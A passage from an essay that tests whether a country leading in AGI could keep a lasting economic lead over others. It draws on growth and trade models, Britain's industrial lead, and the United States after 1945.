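Barriers of this kind have a limited effect in the model of Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*. They assume that a country improves its technology more cheaply the further it is behind, because there is more for it to copy. A country with bad schools or corrupt courts falls behind until copying becomes cheap enough to offset these handicaps. From then on it grows exactly as fast as the leader. Its income relative to the leader's settles at

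q = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g))]^(1/ε)

Here θ is the country's ability to absorb foreign technology, β is the chance that a firm keeps its profits, π is the profit from adopting something new, and Γ is the cost of adopting it. The leader's growth rate is g, and ρ measures people's impatience. ε measures how quickly copying gets cheaper as a country falls behind. If ε is 1, halving β permanently halves the country's relative income but does not change its long-run growth rate.

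The formula also implies that faster growth at the frontier leaves followers further behind. When everyone expects to be much richer soon, investors demand a higher return, so fewer adoption projects are worth paying for until the gap has widened. The table applies the formula to a follower that starts with half the leader's income, with ρ at 2 percent and two illustrative values of ε.

| Leader's growth rate | Follower's relative income if ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
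|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 29% | 38% |
| 18% | 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 6% | 18% |

If ε is 1 and the leader grows at 18 percent, the follower's relative income falls to a fifth of what it was. This matches Coefficient Giving's fivefold shortfall, though the mechanism is different. In both cases the gap widens during the acceleration and then stops widening.

A leader could try to widen the gap by making its technology harder to get. Suppose export controls, which may or may not count as coercion, made adoption ten times as expensive. With ε at 1, the follower would end up ten times poorer relative to the leader than it would otherwise have been, but it would still grow at the leader's rate. This result depends entirely on the assumption that falling behind makes copying easier. If Kokotajlo is right that followers couldn't understand a superintelligent leader's products in time,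 the assumption fails and the gap could keep growing.

The model has no international trade, and the data that Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson compare with it are correlations, which they say don't establish that technology causes development. But the model fits well with another fact they cite, that the distribution of income between countries has been largely stable since the 1950s. The spread has increased only slightly, even though individual countries' growth rates have varied a great deal from decade to decade.

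Some technology also doesn't suit the countries that might copy it. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson cite research on seeds, which breeders in rich countries develop to resist local pests and diseases. The mismatch may explain up to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. An AI leader could similarly leave poor countries behind just by designing AI for its own offices and factories. That AI would suit its rich rivals' offices and factories quite well, so the mismatch wouldn't help the leader dominate them.

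### Advantages of being ahead

#### Where industry settles

Factories buy many of their inputs from other factories, so a carmaker and the firms that make its brakes and glass benefit from being near each other. *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (Krugman and Venables, 1995) models what happens to clusters of such firms as transport gets cheaper.

When transport is very expensive, every country has some manufacturing because importing everything would cost too much. Once transport costs fall below a critical level, firms can serve distant customers from one place, and they gather near their suppliers. The world then splits into an industrial core and a periphery, and the periphery's real income falls. If transport gets cheaper still, being close to suppliers matters less, and lower wages draw factories back to the periphery. Incomes then converge, and the core's real income may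 fall.

This model explains lasting inequality without conquest, and without assuming that the periphery has bad courts or stubborn guilds. Two countries can start out alike and end up in different positions, so a small early lead could decide which of them becomes the core. That makes the model one of the better arguments for a lasting peaceful advantage. Over the past two centuries, the world economy became much more integrated while the gaps between nations widened enormously, as the model predicts for its first phase. But industrialisation and colonial conquest happened over the same period, so the pattern is weak evidence for the model's explanation. The model is also hard to refute with such evidence, because it predicts either divergence or convergence depending on how cheap transport has become.

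It isn't clear which half applies to AI. A company can sell a model's output abroad at almost no transport cost, which suggests the later, converging stage. But chips, robots and power equipment still have to be shipped, and the firms that make them depend on specialised suppliers. AGI could also remove the incentive for industry to move back to the periphery, because a factory staffed by robots doesn't save much by moving to a low-wage country, although it might still move for cheap energy or land.

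#### Learning by doing

Alwyn Young's *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (1991) starts from the fact that people get better at making things by making them. In his model, the learning from each product eventually runs out, so a country keeps improving only if it moves on to newer products. Under free trade, the advanced country makes the newer products, and the less advanced country concentrates on older ones, where little learning remains. Young finds that, compared with no trade, the less advanced country grows at the same rate or more slowly, while the advanced country grows at the same rate or faster.

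Suppose a country has a third of its workers in new industries, where productivity rises 3 percent a year, and the rest in old industries, where it no longer rises. Average productivity at first grows by about 1 percent a year. If cheap imports wipe out the new industries and their workers go back to the old ones, that growth stops. The country's consumers may still be better off for a while, because the imports are cheaper than what they used to buy.

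This is close to Sytsma's loop between deployment and technology, in which the bloc that uses more AI learns more. Young's main assumption is that the lessons stay in the country where people learn them. South Korea and Taiwan fit poorly with the pessimistic reading, since they traded heavily and still moved into increasingly advanced industries, often with foreign machines and designs. For AI, the assumption would hold if the useful experience stayed in the leader's private data and did not spread through products, publications or staff who changed jobs. The follower could also subsidise its own AI industry until it caught up, though it would have to use worse AI in the meantime.

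#### Bargaining power in trade

Around 1950, the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer independently argued that trade works against countries that export raw materials. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and other basic goods. Workers and firms in industrial countries also have enough bargaining power to turn higher productivity into higher wages and profits, while in poor countries higher productivity mostly lowers export prices. Prebisch cited British trade figures in which the price of primary products relative to manufactured goods fell by more than a third between the 1870s and the 1930s.

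Critics replied that Britain's import prices included freight, which was getting cheaper, so the prices that exporters received fell by less. Manufactured goods had also improved, and a higher price for a better machine isn't necessarily a worse deal. Some of the decline remained in better data. In a 1988 study, Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang estimated that the relative price of primary commodities other than fuel fell by about 0.6 percent a year from 1900 to 1986. For a country that exports a fifth of its output, that is a loss of roughly 0.12 percent of income a year, or about a tenth over the whole period. This loss is significant but far too small to explain most of the gap between rich and poor countries.

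Later writers on "unequal exchange" get much larger figures. Jason Hickel and colleagues estimated in 2022 that rich countries gained $10.8 trillion from the rest of the world in 2015 through the labour, land, energy and materials contained in traded goods. They valued these resources at rich-country prices. An hour's work in a poor country sells for less partly because it usually produces less, so this method counts much of the existing inequality as a transfer. It measures how unequal the exchange is by that standard, but it can't establish that the exchange caused the inequality.

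With AI, prices could easily move the other way. Competition among AI companies would make AI cheaper, so countries that export copper or lithium would get more of it for each tonne. Prebisch and Singer's mechanism would favour the leader only if a single seller kept its prices high, and people disagree about whether such monopoly terms amount to coercion.

### Falling prices as a restraint

Abundance would lower the price of a leader's AI services, as it does for ordinary exports. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, estimate that, other things equal, each extra percentage point of growth goes with a fall of about 0.7 points in a country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports).

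To see how much this could matter, suppose a leader and a follower start at the same size, and the leader's physical output grows at 10 percent a year while the follower's grows at 2 percent. The leader exports everything it makes, and its relative price falls by 0.7 percent for every 1 percent rise in its output relative to the follower's.

| Year | Leader's physical output relative to follower's | Relative value at world prices |
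|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 2.5 |

After 40 years the leader produces more than twenty times as much as the follower, but its income buys only two and a half times as much. The rest of the gain has gone to the leader's customers through lower prices, and the follower is richer than it would have been if the leader had not grown.

In the table, the leader's relative income still rises because its growth rate is held fixed. In the theory, falling prices also slow its growth. Factories earn lower returns when their products sell for less, so investors build fewer of them and the country's growth falls back towards the average. Acemoglu and Ventura show that this is enough to keep relative incomes stable even if technology never spreads between countries and a country can keep adding capital without losing productivity at home. This matters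 for AI because most other arguments against lasting dominance depend on followers copying the leader.

The restraint is weaker if the leader has increasing returns, as in Davidson's argument, where the growth rate is proportional to output. If the return on investment also fell by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra output, the growth rate would be proportional to output to the power of 0.3. The leader's growth would still accelerate, but much more slowly. At a hundred times its original size, it would grow about four times as fast as at the start, instead of a hundred times as fast.

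The price effect also depends on specialisation. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, countries make different goods and need each other's, whereas an AGI leader that made most things for itself would have to cut its prices only enough to sell the exports that pay for its remaining imports. The estimate of 0.7 also comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, so nobody knows whether it would hold for a country growing at 30 percent a year.

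### Have poor countries been catching up?

Until the 1990s, the data mostly showed poor countries failing to catch up, which is partly why economists built so many theories of lasting inequality. Two recent studies support the "great convergence" that the Council of Economic Advisers describes. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021) that poor countries had on average grown faster than rich ones since about the mid-1990s. Middle-income countries did especially well, contrary to the popular idea that countries get stuck at that level.

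*Converging to Convergence* (Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, 2021) estimates that countries' incomes diverged at about 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at about 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, a country ten times poorer than another grows about 1.6 percentage points faster, and half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) closes in about a century. The paper attributes the change partly to slower growth in rich countries, which an AI boom would reverse.

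Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina replied that the regressions leave out lasting differences between countries. When they allowed each country its own long-run income level, they found little change in the speed of convergence over time. The two findings can both be right, because poor countries can grow faster than rich ones for twenty years thanks to better policies, high commodity prices or a slowdown elsewhere, even if their underlying tendency to catch up is no stronger than before.

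The evidence from the 2020s is worse for the poorest countries. The World Bank reported in 2024 that about half of the 75 countries eligible for its cheapest loans had been falling further behind the richest economies since 2020. Keller (2026), in *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations*, writes that slow global growth is making it less plausible that poor countries will reach rich countries' living standards. The pandemic and the later rise in interest rates may explain some of this, so it is too early to say that convergence has ended.

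Even if convergence resumes at its 2005–2015 rate, it would reverse a large shock only slowly. Suppose AI widened the gap between two countries from tenfold to fiftyfold, as a ten-year delay in adoption could do at 18 percent growth. At the 2005–2015 convergence rate of 0.7 percent a year, the gap would take about 75 years to return to tenfold. The leader's closest rivals don't depend on this kind of convergence, because they are already near the frontier.

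## Britain's industrial lead

Britain had mechanised cotton spinning and efficient steam engines before anyone else, and for several decades its closest rivals mostly copied them. Britain is therefore the best historical test of what happens to a technological lead when capable followers want to catch up. Davidson also uses Britain as a precedent for a country rising past half of world output.

### How large the lead was

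In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2003) estimated the output of the major economies over two thousand years. The manufacturing shares below come from a Macmillan textbook page, *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, and match estimates by Paul Bairoch, another economic historian.

| Year | Britain's share of world output | Britain's share of world manufacturing |
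|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | – |
| 1700 | 2.9% | – |
| 1750 | – | 1.9% |
| 1800 | – | 4.3% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | – |
| 1860 | – | 19.9% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | – |
| 1880 | – | 22.9% |
| 1900 | – | 18.5% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | – |

Britain was never the world's largest economy. In 1870 China still produced 17 percent of world output, India 12 percent and the United States almost as much as Britain. Britain's lead in manufacturing was much clearer, but its share of world manufacturing never reached a quarter, and by 1900 the United States had passed it with 23.6 percent. Bairoch's figures for industrial output per head (in Macmillan's *National and International Variations*), multiplied by Maddison's populations, imply that in 1913 the United States manufactured more than twice as much as Britain, and Germany slightly more than Britain.

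The rise was also slow. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power did not noticeably raise productivity until after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

All of these numbers are rough. Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's earlier dataset, on which the 2003 tables build, contained a lot of "guesstimation" for the years before 1870. Maddison thought Bairoch's estimates of national income should be treated with caution, especially for Asia and Latin America, because Bairoch often relied on personal estimates he never published.

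Bairoch and Maddison disagreed most about how rich Asia had been. Bairoch put China's income per person in 1800 at about Western Europe's level, while Maddison put it at half that level in 1820. If Bairoch's view held for 1820, world output would have been a third larger than Maddison thought, and Britain's share would have been 3.9 percent instead of 5.2. The later rise in Britain's share would then look steeper, but its share in 1870 would hardly change unless China's income that year was also higher than Maddison estimated.

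### The eightfold claim

Forethought states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. Davidson's footnotes show that he multiplies American output by eight and holds everyone else's fixed, rather than multiplying the American share, which would go from 25 percent to 200 percent. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 8/11 of the total, or about 73 percent. The same calculation takes China from a fifth of world output to two thirds.

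This method is sound. When a country's share is tiny, multiplying that share by eight gives nearly the same result as multiplying the ratio of its share to everyone else's by eight. For a country that starts with a quarter, only the ratio works, because eight times its share would be 200%.

A bigger problem is that the dates include centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to another of Forethought's footnotes, Britain's share rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, but James Watt did not patent his steam engine until 1769. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share had already grown about two and a half times by 1700, so the Industrial Revolution cannot explain that part of the rise.

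The next table repeats Davidson's calculation for different periods. It also includes a lower starting point, because Maddison measured output at purchasing power parity, and on that measure the United States now has about 15 percent of the world total.

| Period | Growth in Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's | American share after a similar rise, starting from 25% | Starting from 15% |
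|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.6 times | 74% | 60% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3 times | 53% | 37% |
| 1700–1913 | 3.0 times | 50% | 35% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 37% | 24% |

Davidson's threshold for outgrowing the world is a share of one half, and whether a rise like Britain's would take the United States past it depends on the dates chosen. About half of the proportional rise in Britain's share between 1700 and 1870 came from its population growing faster than the world's. An AGI leader could add AI workers faster than any population has ever grown, so this counts against Davidson less than it may seem to.

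He could also make a stronger case from manufacturing, which the new machines transformed as AGI might transform the whole economy. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, mostly after industrialisation had begun. A similar change in the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would take the United States from 25 percent of world output to 84. Britain's history shows that a leader's share can rise a long way, but it isn't much use as a forecast, because it would put the United States anywhere between 24 and 84 percent of world output, depending on what we measure and when.

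### Keeping the machines at home

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. A worker abroad who ignored an official order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, and in the 1780s it extended the ban to tools for making iron and steel. It repealed the emigration law in 1824, began to license some machinery exports in 1825, and dropped the machinery ban entirely in 1843.

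The emigration law coerced British workers by threatening them with punishment. The machinery ban was an export control, and people disagree about whether export controls coerce foreign buyers.

Neither law could stop people from carrying designs abroad in their memory. Samuel Slater had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, the developer of the water-powered spinning frame. In 1789 Slater sailed to the United States without any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had Arkwright's type of machinery running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British factories, memorised what he could about their power looms, and built a version back in the United States with a mechanic's help.

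William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, took wool-spinning machinery to what is now Belgium in 1799. His son John founded an ironworks and engineering firm at Seraing in 1817 with support from the Dutch king. John is said to have boasted that he had every new English invention within ten days. The historian David Landes estimated that there were at least 2,000 skilled British workers on the Continent in 1825. Prussia's technical institute bought foreign machines, had students take them apart, and passed what they learned to manufacturers.

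The bans may still have slowed the followers, because smuggled machines were expensive and of little use without someone who could run them. But British cotton manufacturers wanted to keep machinery from their foreign competitors, while the engineers who made it wanted foreign customers, and the engineers won in 1843. One of the largest firms, Platt Brothers of Oldham, later equipped much of Japan's cotton industry, which by the 1930s was exporting more cloth than Britain. Davidson expects the same conflict of interest between a government that wants to outgrow the world and the companies that could sell abroad.

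### How fast the followers caught up

Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head set Britain's level in 1900 at 100. They are averages over whole populations, so a large country can have a big industrial region and still score low.

| Country | 1750 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| Belgium | 9 | 14 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
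| United States | 4 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Among the dates in the table, Britain's lead over the other industrial countries was largest in 1860, when it manufactured about three times as much per head as the United States and more than four times as much as Germany. By 1913, it manufactured only about a third more per head than Germany and less than the United States. The other countries therefore took about two generations to close most of the gap, even though many of the techniques had reached them much earlier.

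Germany's lag in years shrank more slowly than the ratio did. In 1880 its industrial output per head was at the level Britain had reached fifty years earlier, and in 1913 it was still about 35 years behind. That lag did Germany little harm because Britain's industrial output per head was by then growing at less than 1 percent a year. Had it been growing at the 18 percent in Coefficient Giving's scenario, a 35-year lag would have left Germany with a small fraction of Britain's output per head. Britain's example is therefore evidence that capable countries copy a leader, but much weaker evidence that they would copy fast enough during an AI boom.

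Britain showed no sign of pulling away faster as it grew. According to Maddison, total British output rose by 2.05 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, slightly less than Belgium's and slightly more than Germany's. Over the next four decades British growth fell to 1.9 percent, while Germany grew at 2.8 percent and the United States, helped by immigration, at 3.9 percent. World growth accelerated, but the countries behind Britain got most of the benefit.

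*Britain Was Too Small*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the Industrial Revolution was an advance by Western Europe as a whole, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours while the region gained a lot relative to everyone else. Maddison's figures fit this quite well after 1820. Britain produced 23 percent of Western Europe's output in 1820, 27 percent in 1870 and 25 percent in 1913. Between 1820 and 1913, Western Europe's share of world output rose from 23 to 33 percent.

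### Where Britain used force

India and China are the exceptions to this record of catching up. In 1750 Britain's industrial output per head was only slightly higher than theirs. By 1913 it was 38 times China's and nearly 60 times India's, if Bairoch's thinly documented figures for Asia are right. Britain also used more force against these two countries during this period than against any other country in the table.

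#### Indian textiles

Indian cotton cloth was so popular in early eighteenth-century Britain that Parliament banned most of it to protect British producers. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, took control of Bengal after 1757 and later of most of India. By the 1820s British machines were spinning yarn far more cheaply than people could by hand, and British cloth entered India at low duties while Indian cloth faced high ones in Britain. South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5 percent in 1750 to 1.7 percent in 1900.

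Britain won the Indian market with cheap goods, and political control then made it harder for Indian manufacturers to win it back. Cheap machine-made yarn would have ruined many Indian spinners under any government, as it ruined hand spinners in Britain. The United States was free to protect its new mills, and the tariff it put on British cloth in 1816 gave them time to learn. India's government, however, answered to London. When it needed revenue in the 1890s and imposed a 3.5 percent duty on imported cotton cloth, it put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire would not lose business.

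#### The Opium Wars

China's economy in 1820 was about six times the size of Britain's, according to Maddison's figures. British merchants sold Indian opium in China illegally, and Britain sent a fleet after a Chinese official confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it in 1839. The treaty that ended the war in 1842 opened five ports, gave Britain Hong Kong and made China pay 21 million silver dollars. A later agreement held Chinese tariffs to around 5 percent, and a second war, from 1856 to 1860, opened more of the country.

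It is hard to tell how much these treaties held back Chinese industry, because China also went through the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed tens of millions of people. Japan had to sign similar treaties in the 1850s, after the American navy forced it to open its ports, and still became an industrial power. But Britain was able to defeat China with steamships and better guns when it produced only a small fraction of the world's output, so Davidson's measure of output is a poor guide to whether a country can coerce others. An AI leader might likewise be able to coerce others long before it could outgrow them, and would then have less reason to wait for its economy to grow.

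#### Slavery and cotton

In the 1850s, enslaved people in the American South grew roughly three quarters of the raw cotton that British mills used. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and it did not force the United States to sell the cotton, which mill owners bought through ordinary trade. A country's lead can therefore depend on violence in its supply chain even when its foreign relations look peaceful.

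That supply chain was also a weakness, because the world's leading industrial power depended on imported cotton for its largest export industry. When the American Civil War cut off the supply, hundreds of thousands of Lancashire workers lost some or all of their work, and the mills turned to India and Egypt for cotton.

### Empire or invention?

Historians disagree about whether Britain would have industrialised without all this. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China and Western Europe were similarly developed as late as 1750, and that both were running short of land. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had conveniently located coal and could get cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. He calculates that replacing its American cotton with wool in 1830 would have required over 23 million acres of extra pasture, more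 than all of Britain's farmland. He calls land abroad that relieves such a shortage "ghost acreage".

Joseph Inikori's *Africans and the Industrial Revolution in England* (2002) puts more weight on markets. Enslaved Africans and their descendants produced most of what the Americas exported in the eighteenth century, and this trade created customers for British goods. Inikori points out that the industrialising regions, such as Lancashire and the West Midlands, were the ones selling overseas, while southern counties that depended on customers at home fell behind.

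On the other side, Joel Mokyr argues that Britain industrialised because its scientists, craftsmen and manufacturers shared useful knowledge unusually well. Britain had so many skilled mechanics that it often put French inventions, such as chlorine bleaching, to use sooner than France did. Deirdre McCloskey credits a change in attitudes that gave merchants and inventors new dignity. She notes that many countries, including Spain and Portugal, had empires and slaves but no industrial revolution, and that the profits of empire were tiny compared with the later rise in incomes. In a 1982 article that many historians on this side cite, Patrick O'Brien estimated that trade with the periphery could have paid for only about 15 percent of British investment during the Industrial Revolution.

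Maddison also rejects Pomeranz's starting point. He cites evidence that in 1800 the share of people living in towns was three times as high in Western Europe as in China, and that Chinese life expectancy was two thirds of Western Europe's. He estimates that income per person in 1750 was about $870 in the lower Yangtze, China's richest region, and more than $1,400 in Britain. He adds that China had its own ghost acres in Manchuria, but its rulers forbade people to settle there.

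Britain's growth may still have depended on foreign markets, despite the low profits and the head start over China. *Britain Was Too Small* quotes a counterfactual estimate that without easy access to those markets, British incomes would have risen by 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45 percent, and productivity would have grown about half as fast. In this scenario, the inventions still happen, but Britain can't sell enough cloth to benefit much from them. According to the same passage, military power opened those markets.

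That credit is only partly deserved. Britain also sold a great deal to continental Europe and the United States, which could have refused to buy, and most of its cotton came from the United States, by then independent. The counterfactual measures the value of trade but doesn't show how much of that trade needed a navy.

Mokyr and McCloskey probably explain better why the machines appeared in Britain, while Pomeranz and Inikori explain better why the industry built on them grew so large. Belgium and Germany industrialised before they had overseas colonies, so a follower evidently didn't need them. But both countries were copying techniques that Britain had developed while it was selling to an imperial market. Britain is the only example of a country industrialising first, and it had an empire, so we can't tell whether a country without one could have done the same.

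### The telegraph network

Britain's submarine telegraph cables are a clearer example of power from owning infrastructure. Reddy, writing on Substack, compares them to AI. Cables were expensive, and each new connection made a network more useful, so everyone had an incentive to use the largest network. British firms also had most of the ships that could lay and repair cables, and the empire had islands where they could land them. In the early 1890s British companies owned about two thirds of the world's cables. By 1902 the "All-Red Line" circled the globe, landing almost entirely on British territory.

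For most of this period, other countries used Britain's cable network because it was good, and they paid the going rate, so Britain wasn't coercing them. This began to change in 1899, when Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa during the Boer War and restricted the use of codes, including in messages that had nothing to do with the fighting. Whether this was coercion is disputed, because Britain was setting terms on its own cables but its customers had no good alternative.

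In August 1914, within a day of declaring war, Britain cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. This was a use of force, since it destroyed another country's property. German messages then had to travel by radio or over other countries' cables, many of which passed through Britain. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a message in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and publishing it helped bring the Americans into the war.

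Reddy argues that Britain's power to coerce came more from its ability to grant or withhold access than from ships or guns. This seems right for the censorship but not for the cable-cutting. Britain could cut German cables and protect its own because its navy controlled the sea, and owning the best telegraph company would not have been enough.

Britain's leverage also weakened as Britain used it. The censorship of 1899 led France and Germany to build more cables of their own, and Britain's share of the world network fell to a little over half within a decade. Radio then let everyone bypass the cables, though the British could listen to that too. Reddy concludes that Britain's advantage lasted only as long as the alternatives were expensive or inferior. The same would be true of a country that supplied the world's AI from its own data centres. A government that saw a neighbour lose access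 would have a strong reason to pay for a substitute, even an inferior one.

Britain's industrial lead ended with several industrial powers of similar strength, and Britain could not dictate to any of them. Even with a navy that no rival could match, Britain and India together produced only about 21 percent of world output in 1870, and Britain held India by conquest. A peaceful leader would have lacked India, the Chinese treaties and perhaps some of Britain's customers, so nothing in the British record suggests that it would have come closer to lasting dominance.

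## The United States after 1945 and the limits of analogy

The United States came out of the Second World War with a larger lead than Britain had ever had, and for four years it also had the world's only atomic bombs. Most of its rivals were in ruins or in debt to it, and it then helped several of them catch up.

### How large the lead was

Statistics for 1945 are patchy. In 1948 the United States still accounted for roughly 45 percent of the world's industrial production, according to *Chickens home to roost* (2012), a book chapter on the postwar American economy. American GDP was nearly twice that of Britain, Germany, France and Japan combined.

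The US share of world output depends on the measure. The purchasing-power figures below come from The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet*. The others, which appear to use market prices, come from the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018).

| Year | American share at purchasing power | At market prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 19% | – |
| 1950 | 27% | – |
| 1960 | – | 40% |
| 1970 | – | 39% |
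| 1980 | – | 26% |
| 1990 | – | 26% |
| 1998 | 22% | – |

The right-hand column makes the decline look larger than it was. Nearly all of the fall came in the 1970s, when the dollar lost much of its value against the yen and the German mark. A strong dollar briefly raised the share back to around a third in the mid-1980s. At purchasing power parity, the US share fell by only about five percentage points in half a century. It did not reach Davidson's threshold of one half on either measure.

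The American lead also owed a lot to the damage the war did to other countries. The economist Alexander Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948, which suggests that building ships and bombers did not make American industry more productive. Part of the lead was bound to disappear quickly, because rebuilding a bombed factory is easier than learning to run one for the first time. An AI lead that came from better technology might not disappear as quickly.

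### Four years with the only bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Until then, the United States could have attacked Soviet cities without risking nuclear retaliation, but its arsenal was small, with nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948 by the official count.

During those four years the Soviet Union helped communists take power across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, which the Americans supplied by air. In China, the communists won most of a civil war against a US-backed government. The United States could not dictate these outcomes over the opposition of one determined rival, let alone that of all other countries combined.

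Some of this was restraint. In 1946 the American government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and eventually giving up its bombs. The Soviet government refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were working. A president willing to threaten nuclear war might have gained more from the monopoly, but that would have been coercion even in the narrowest sense.

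### Paying for rivals

American leaders had more choice about their economic lead. In 1944 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed stripping Germany of its heavy industry, but the government decided to rebuild it instead. Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, roughly 1 percent of American output a year. It also paid for thousands of European managers and engineers to tour American factories, whereas Britain had once made it a crime to recruit its skilled workers for jobs abroad.

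The United States also let Japan sell to American consumers while Japan protected its own market, and American companies sold their technology cheaply. In the early 1950s, the company that became Sony paid $25,000 for a licence to make transistors.

It is hard to say how much difference the help made. Marshall aid came to only 2 or 3 percent of the recipients' income, and Western Europe already had the engineers and most of the factories it needed. Without American money, it would probably still have recovered, but more slowly. Access to the American market may have mattered more, especially for Japan.

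The United States was much less generous to its enemies. From around 1950 it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. (Whether such export controls count as coercion is disputed.) The countries with access to American technology caught up, and the Soviet Union did not. The refusal to sell may have held it back, but so may its planned economy. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, blames the Soviet failure in computing on planners in Moscow who controlled all research, when the task called for many independent experiments. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the countries under export controls also had planned economies.

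American leaders wanted allies against the Soviet Union and customers who could afford American exports. A country that led in AI, with no serious rival and with robots to make whatever it used to import, would have neither motive. American generosity in the 1940s is therefore a poor guide to what such a country would do.

### How far the followers caught up

From 1950 to the early 1970s, Western European incomes per person grew by about 3.8 percent a year, twice the long-run rate of the leading economies. On Maddison's estimates, Western European incomes rose from a little under half of the American level to about two thirds. Japanese incomes rose from a fifth to about two thirds over the same period. South Korea started later, at less than a tenth, and had reached about half by 2001.

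In Frey's account, Western Europe grew quickly by adopting American mass production in one industry after another. By the 1970s, it had run out of American methods to adopt. Japanese companies mostly refined Western products such as the colour television, and they became very good at it. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones.

These gains changed the shares of world output less than one might expect. In the 1960s Time magazine reported United Nations figures showing that Japan's industrial output had quadrupled since 1938. But output had nearly tripled across the whole non-communist world, so Japan's share of that output had risen by only about a third. Western Europe's share of world GDP fell from 34 percent in 1913 to 20 percent in 1998 because its population grew slowly. Japan's share of world GDP rose from 3 percent in 1950 to 8 percent. If it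 had stayed at 3 percent, the United States' share at the end of the century would have been about 23 percent instead of 22.

Europe and Japan also stopped catching up with the United States before they had closed the gap. Frey argues that they had built their institutions for copying, with close coordination between banks, governments and large companies, and that these institutions held them back once there was nothing left to copy. The United States has remained richer per person than its large rivals for more than a century. A lead can evidently last a long time without growing or allowing the leader to dictate to countries of similar size.

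### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and were strong in semiconductors. The usual theory of how countries rise, which political scientists call the leading-sector account, holds that a country gets ahead by monopolising innovation in the most important new industries. By this account, Japan's position in those industries should have been enough.

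In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it invents the technology first. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other inventions. Ding argues that a country most needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own workplaces, and an education system that trains them.

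Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, review the book and print Ding's reply. His three historical cases are:

- Britain in the First Industrial Revolution, which spread mechanisation through many industries, helped by institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings.
- The United States around 1900. Germany had the better chemists, but American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and their productivity pulled ahead.
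- The United States against Japan. Computers spread much further through the American economy, including its services, and a productivity boom followed in the 1990s.

Ding also compares a larger group of countries statistically and finds support for a link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers. By the same reasoning, he thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to benefit from AI.

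If Ding is right, having the best AI model matters less than people racing to build AGI assume, because a follower with a slightly worse model and more people who can use it could end up more productive. But a follower would not have this advantage over a leader that is also better at putting its inventions to use, as the United States was in the 1990s.

AGI might also remove the bottleneck that Ding emphasises. An AI that can do an engineer's work could install itself in a factory that has no engineers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly ask in their review whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and can drive its own spread. Countries with poor technical education would gain the most if someone sold them the AI.

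#### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory only works in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, and by then the shift in power is well under way. He also says the book leaves out politics. Governments in it don't choose between policies or bear the consequences, whereas the postwar United States chose to let its technology spread. Wei and Solingen ask when and why a leading power would do that, and they give American policy towards China as another example.

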